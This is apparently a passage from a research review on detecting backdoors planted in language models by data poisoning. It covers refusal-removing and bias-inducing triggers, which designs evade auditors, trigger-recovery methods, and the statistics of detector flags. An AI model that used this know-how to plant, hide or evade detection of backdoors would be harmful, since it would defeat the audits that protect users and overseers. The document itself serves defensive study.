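Two of ToxScreen's trigger types depend on meaning. To test one of them, the researchers poisoned models with various titles and nicknames for a US president, then tried a version of the name that never appeared in training. In the 8B model, the names of two other presidents also worked, with attack success rates of up to 97%. This may be partly because the 8B model's refusals are generally weak, but these names also had a ρ of 0.14 to 0.22, as a real trigger would. The model seems to have learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

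This resembles Lamerton and Roger's model trained without near misses, whose loyalty spread to similar politicians. The spread makes the backdoor easier for an auditor to find, since any of several names could reveal it, but the auditor would recover only the general category and not the attacker's intended target.

In the other case, the model turns negative about a famous entrepreneur. This is closer to a narrow backdoor whose trigger is the class of request. The researchers consider it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, since someone who doesn't already suspect the target can't find it by searching for odd tokens. It was also among the most reliable, working in 55% to 100% of cases across the six base models.

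The near-zero rates without the trigger are weaker evidence than they seem. The judge counted only negative remarks about the entrepreneur, and the control prompts didn't mention him, so a model had little chance to fail. The test would not have detected negativity that had spread to other entrepreneurs. The look-up has a similar problem, because its judge has to be told whose treatment to assess.

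An auditor could search through subjects instead of strings. For example, they could ask five questions about each of 1,000 famous people, for a total of only 5,000 questions. If the backdoor works 55% of the time and the answers are independent, at least one of the five answers about the target will be negative with 98% probability. The auditor would still have to distinguish planted hostility from ordinary criticism. A backdoor that removes refusals for one class of request might be easier to recognise, because a harmful answer is more clearly wrong than a negative opinion. But searching by class works only if the class alone is the trigger.

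### Working backwards from the planted answer

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a backdoor's planted reply to recover its trigger when the trigger is a concept. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about a certain subject, such as fruit. Using only ordinary prompts, they calculated which sparse autoencoder features most affected the probability of that reply. For the fruit backdoor, the top two features were about fruit and harvests.

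They also built a backdoor that needed both fruit and snow sports, just as a narrow backdoor can require both a class and a signal. With ordinary prompts, the calculation found only features related to snow. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found features related to fruit. A second method, which searches for a small combination of features that produces the planted reply, found both subjects in one step. In a blind test, one researcher used this method to identify a colleague's backdoor, which was triggered by astrology combined with prophetic language.

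This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can recover a trigger defined by meaning, but the test was easy because the replies were fixed sentences that contained clues to their triggers. The fruit reply, for example, mentioned a dislike of fruit. The method still worked, however, when the researchers gave it only "I won't answer".

The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents that made it warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. Starting from the warning, they found ways to make the model give it, but none pointed to peanuts. In an ordinary model, they also couldn't reliably work back from the names of Mars's two moons to Mars. Versions that did not start from a known answer failed even on the fruit backdoor, and the researchers have stopped work on the problem.

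A scanner has no fixed reply to start from when a backdoor removes refusals, because the reply depends on the request. An auditor could supply a harmful reply, but would have to choose its subject, which is what the auditor is trying to find.

Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoors triggered by particular words with backdoors triggered by a topic, mostly in Llama-2-7B. The study measured how biased the answers became, how much general ability the model kept, whether the bias survived two removal methods, and how much those methods reduced the model's general ability. It did not test whether anyone could detect the backdoors or recover the triggers.

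An unpoisoned model's answers scored 0.13 for negativity on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest topic-triggered attack raised the average to between 0.37 and 0.48, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for the word-triggered attacks. Better training data may explain part of this gap, because a more capable model wrote the answers for the topic-triggered attack. Both removal methods weakened the backdoors, but they either made the model considerably less capable or took a lot of computing power. The method that didn't use a second model left much of the bias from the strongest topic-triggered attack.

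### Would a confined backdoor leave the model easy to jailbreak?

Even when ToxScreen couldn't find a trigger, it revealed that some of the poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak with almost any added token, a possible warning sign. The 8B and 12B models with refusal-removing backdoors complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively, without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that such weakness is itself a reason not to deploy a model.

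The backdoors also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10%. Average scores across four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean controls. But an auditor without a clean version of the model to compare against would have trouble noticing shifts of this size.

General weakness is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't identify a backdoor. The thousands of abliterated models that Harabor and colleagues counted would look just as weak, because their makers openly removed the refusals.

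Some evidence suggests that the weakness might persist in a more carefully confined backdoor. The ToxScreen training data already included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, yet the 8B and 12B models still complied with such requests too often. Hughes and colleagues also trained poisoned models to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts. Triggers then removed refusals in only about 9% of cases, compared with 39% for similar models trained without this constraint. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers mostly survived in the smaller models. Removing refusals may therefore require changes that also affect how a model handles prompts without the trigger, though the researchers tried few settings and the constraint badly damaged their 8B models.

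In the benchmark's main experiments, however, the strongest refusal-removing backdoors made the 7B and 70B models comply with 64% and 40% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but only 1% and 0% without it. Mushtaq and colleagues' best model also kept its refusals in other classes after losing most of its safety refusals. A well-confined backdoor could leave ordinary refusal scores looking normal, so normal scores should give an auditor little reassurance.

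However, direct requests may not show the whole effect. A model can refuse a plain request but readily comply when someone adds a few random tokens. Mushtaq and colleagues didn't test this, and Hughes and colleagues don't separate their jailbreak results by class of harm. If a narrow backdoor weakened refusals mainly in and around its target class, an auditor could use the results for each class to decide where to look, even without knowing the secret phrase.

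## Must the defender know what the backdoor does?

Researchers disagree about whether a defender can find a backdoor without knowing what behaviour it produces. In a 2026 post about ToxScreen, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor unless they know its objective. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model capable and well behaved enough to pass ordinary audits. Haselhorst and colleagues say their method, activation-matched finetuning, needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

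### Finding something odd and calling it malicious

Hughes and colleagues give two reasons. One is that language models have many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model answers in Spanish when asked to, and inside the model this rule may look much like a backdoor. A detector that flagged every such rule would raise many false alarms, so the defender has to know which behaviours would be malicious.

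This is a good argument about calling a behaviour malicious, but it has less force against a method that only ranks prompts by how unusually the suspect model behaves on them. The clean reference model also answers in Spanish on request, so that behaviour mostly cancels out in the comparison. Some of the remaining differences will be innocent too. If a bookshop had trained its assistant to mention its book club whenever a customer sounds lonely, prompts about loneliness might rank high. A human auditor still has to read the top of the list and decide what is harmful, as Haselhorst and colleagues intend.

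Much of the disagreement is therefore about the reference model. Hughes and colleagues think a defender will rarely have one they can trust. Without one, the defender needs another way to set aside the harmless behaviours, such as knowing the objective.

The other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. This is true of the model's answers almost by definition. But knowing the objective doesn't make a dormant backdoor leave a trace. It only helps the auditor choose prompts and recognise when one has triggered the backdoor.

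Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether a dormant backdoor can avoid leaving traces inside the model. They retrained their Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing internally from the clean model on near misses and ordinary prompts. The penalty made the trace harder to find, but it also made the backdoor much less reliable. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked every time, and ordinary Harry Potter questions ranked first among the 518 groups. With a mild penalty, those questions fell to 31st place, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time and misfired on 8% of other prompts. With the strongest penalty, the questions fell to 86th place and the backdoor worked 13% of the time.

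That is one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did evade individual detection methods. Activation-matched finetuning also reads activations only at the end of the prompt, so it could miss a rule that the model checks only while writing its answer.

### When the defender suspects only missing refusals

For narrow backdoors, the most realistic case lies between these two positions. An auditor may suspect that a model no longer refuses some class of request but not know which class. In ToxScreen's terms, this auditor knows the objective but not the trigger or the target class.

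Even this much knowledge is enough to answer most of the Spanish objection. If a model gives harmful answers to one class of request and refuses the rest, the auditor can recognise the failure whatever the class is. The auditor can also limit the search to kinds of harmful request. But the suspicion doesn't help them guess a secret phrase.

The table shows how several published methods could use this suspicion and what researchers have tried so far.

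| Method | How it could use the suspicion | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates by class | Look for a class with unusually few refusals | Ordinary models |
| Token look-up in ToxScreen | Count harmful answers after adding each candidate token | Backdoors that remove refusals generally, with the trigger on the list |
| Curvature ratio ρ in ToxScreen | Use the refusal direction to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks | The same kind of backdoor |
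| Activation-matched finetuning | Compare scores across classes of harmful request | Universal jailbreak backdoors, without using the suspicion |
| Reading weight changes as words | Look for refusal words near the top of the list | A general refusal-removing backdoor, whose harmless control looked similar |
| Comparing harm and refusal signals | Look for requests with a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal | Models without planted backdoors |

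ToxScreen comes closest to the partial-knowledge case, because its defender knows that refusals may be missing but doesn't know the trigger. Hughes and colleagues report that combining the refusal signal with the curvature measurement recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while gradient-based search never recovered it. But the combined method was again searching a list that included the trigger.

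A simpler check compared the length of the refusal direction at every layer in clean and backdoored versions of six models. It failed because the lengths were almost identical in most of the models, and the differences in the rest were too small to use.

These backdoors also worked on harmful requests that the models had not seen in training. A backdoor limited to one class of request would be much harder to find with the same look-up. If the auditor uses 160 harmful prompts, eight from each of 20 classes, a trigger that works on only one class adds at most eight harmful answers, or 5 percentage points. The auditor could easily miss it among the tokens that act as jailbreaks.

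Scoring each class separately would reveal the trigger, but with 24,000 candidate tokens, the defender would have to check 480,000 combinations of token and class. If a typical token makes the model comply with any given prompt 20% of the time, about 40 combinations would produce at least seven harmful answers out of eight by chance. Using 20 prompts per class instead of eight would nearly eliminate these false positives, but the search would then need 9.6 million answers and would still cover only single tokens.

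No experiment described so far asked an auditor to find the one class of refusals missing from a model. Lamerton and Roger varied how much their auditors knew, but those auditors were looking for a secret loyalty.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Some backdoors are undetectable in principle, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it.

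Let D be any test that runs in a feasible amount of time. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model) ≈ 0

A test that caught 90% of these backdoored models would therefore also flag about 90% of clean ones.

One of their constructions adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model misbehaves only when its input contains a valid signature, so an auditor can't distinguish it from the original by testing its answers. Examining the weights might reveal the check, but the auditor still couldn't produce an input that passes it. This construction assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

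Another construction is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to small networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker draws that layer's weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling this distribution from ordinary randomness is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for another type of small network relies on how hard it is to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

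Both constructions require access that data poisoning doesn't give, since the attacker edits the model in one and tampers with its random numbers in the other, while a poisoner can only add examples to a dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier defences found statistical traces of poisoning. Developers also train every layer of a language model at length after setting its initial random weights, and it is an open question whether the hidden pattern could survive that training. The result rules out a detector that catches every possible backdoor, but it doesn't show how hard it is to detect one planted by poisoning.

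AI systems produced several new results in cryptography in 2026, so these assumptions are worth checking again. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on some lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on general lattices, without that special structure, so its assumption seems to be intact.

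Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results. If the affected algorithms include some signature schemes, an attacker could use a different scheme, because the signature construction works with almost any.

CIRG, Anthropic and OpenAI don't discuss backdoors, so these connections are inferences. The connections also matter little for poisoned language models, which don't depend on either construction.

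### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A defender who monitors a model in use has an easier task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f, which answers yes or no to every input, and how often each input occurs.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but on no more than a small share ε of inputs overall.
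4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

If computing power is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

1 − constant × d × ε

or one half, whichever is larger. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a function to match every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If d is 1,000, the defence works well only when the attacker changes far fewer than one input in 1,000.

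The winning strategy doesn't need a description of the backdoor. The defender trains a new function on a sample of the suspect function's outputs, then checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. A small sample rarely includes an input that the attacker changed, so the new function usually learns only the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Activation-matched finetuning uses a similar idea.

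This supports the view that a defender doesn't always need to know what a backdoor does, but the guarantee doesn't extend to narrow backdoors in language models. Someone planting a narrow backdoor chooses the target class deliberately, and Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily make the backdoor undetectable. The family of functions is also far too flexible. For a model with billions of weights, d could well be in the billions, so the guarantee would apply only if the backdoor affected much less than one prompt in a billion, while a targeted class of requests might easily account for one in 100,000.

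Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence exists for the family of all reasonably small programs. The proof assumes that an attacker can obfuscate programs, meaning rewrite them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two obfuscated programs with the same behaviour. But the attacker in this proof writes the program directly, whereas an attacker who poisons data has to rely on training to produce the backdoor. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction, though a trained model could still be hard to understand in a looser sense.

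### What poisoning can teach, a defender can learn

In Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Kaneko proves that a defender can reconstruct any trigger rule planted this way, given access to the model and as many labelled examples of triggering and non-triggering prompts as the attacker used.

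The proof relies on the attacker's training procedure, which takes labelled examples and produces a model that applies the rule to new prompts. The defender can run the same procedure on their own labelled examples, so they can learn any rule that an attacker can plant by poisoning. In the bookshop, the defender would train a second assistant on questions marked as triggering or not, then see which new questions make it reveal an ending.

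Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. In the easy case, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. A harder rule made the trigger depend on a weighted sum of all the numbers, with secret weights. The table gives the accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggering examples. Guessing would give 50%.

| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
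|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sum with secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but did not generalise to new ones. When writing style triggered the backdoor, the attacker averaged 79% and the defender 80%.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and finding these is usually the hardest part. Kaneko applies the result only to reconstructing a rule, not to detecting whether a backdoor exists.

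One experiment did start without labelled examples, using backdoors that required several strings to appear together, much as a narrow backdoor can require both a class and a phrase. An existing trigger-finding method proposed likely prompts, and the defender labelled each one by checking whether the model gave the planted reply. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. However, the method searched for a fixed reply that the defender already knew. The experiment is therefore consistent with the claim that knowing the objective helps, but it provides little evidence about backdoors whose harmful answers vary with the request.

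The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't assume that a backdoor in it would have come from poisoned data.

### How much a flag proves

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. These are the results for 100,000 models:

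| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The probability that a flagged model is poisoned is 90 / (90 + 4,995), or about 2%. This depends heavily on the share of models that are poisoned to begin with. If one model in ten from a particular source were poisoned, the probability for a flagged model from that source would be 67%.

Follow-up evidence changes the odds according to a simple rule:

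new odds = old odds × (share of poisoned models with the evidence / share of clean models with it)

The odds that a flagged model is poisoned are about 1 to 56. To raise them to even, new evidence has to be about 56 times as common among flagged models that are poisoned as among flagged models that are clean.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the probability from 2% to about 24% if its errors were independent of the first detector's. If it instead flagged half of the clean models that the first flagged, the probability would reach only 3%. Such overlap is likely when both detectors compare a model with the same reference, because ordinary differences in safety training could cause false alarms in both.

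Published tests are often too small to show how much a second detector would add. The main test of Microsoft's scanner included only 13 clean models, so the scanner's false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. At that rate, a positive result would raise the probability that a model is poisoned from 2% to only 7%. Researchers would need to test about 190 clean models without a false alarm to show that a positive result means at least a 50% chance of poisoning.

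The scanner may also respond weakly to some backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own models and found little sign that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, although activation-matched finetuning strengthened the signs.

Evidence from the model's behaviour could be much stronger. The auditor could test the highest-ranked class of harmful requests with new prompts, along with near misses from neighbouring classes. The prompts have to be new because an auditor who checks 314 classes, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, will get about 16 false alarms from a clean model.

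Suppose that 45 of the 90 poisoned models comply with requests in one class and refuse the near misses, while the other 45 need a secret phrase and look normal without it. Suppose also that 10 of the 4,995 clean models show the same pattern because their developers deliberately relaxed refusals for one class. Then 45 of the 55 models that show the pattern are poisoned, so a model that shows it has an 82% chance of being poisoned.

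A recovered trigger would be stronger evidence if it removed refusals on new prompts but had no such effect on a matched clean model. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues found that in the cases where a planted trigger stood out most clearly, clean controls had no comparable outliers. Poisoned examples in the training data would be even more direct evidence because they show how the model learned the behaviour, though they might not show that anyone intended it.

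If the hypothetical detector catches 90% of all backdoors, a model that passes has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being poisoned, down from 1 in 1,000 before the test. If it catches only 20% of narrow backdoors, and all the poisoned models have narrow ones, the chance is still about 1 in 1,200. Haselhorst and colleagues warn auditors not to treat a clean result from their own method as a safety certificate.
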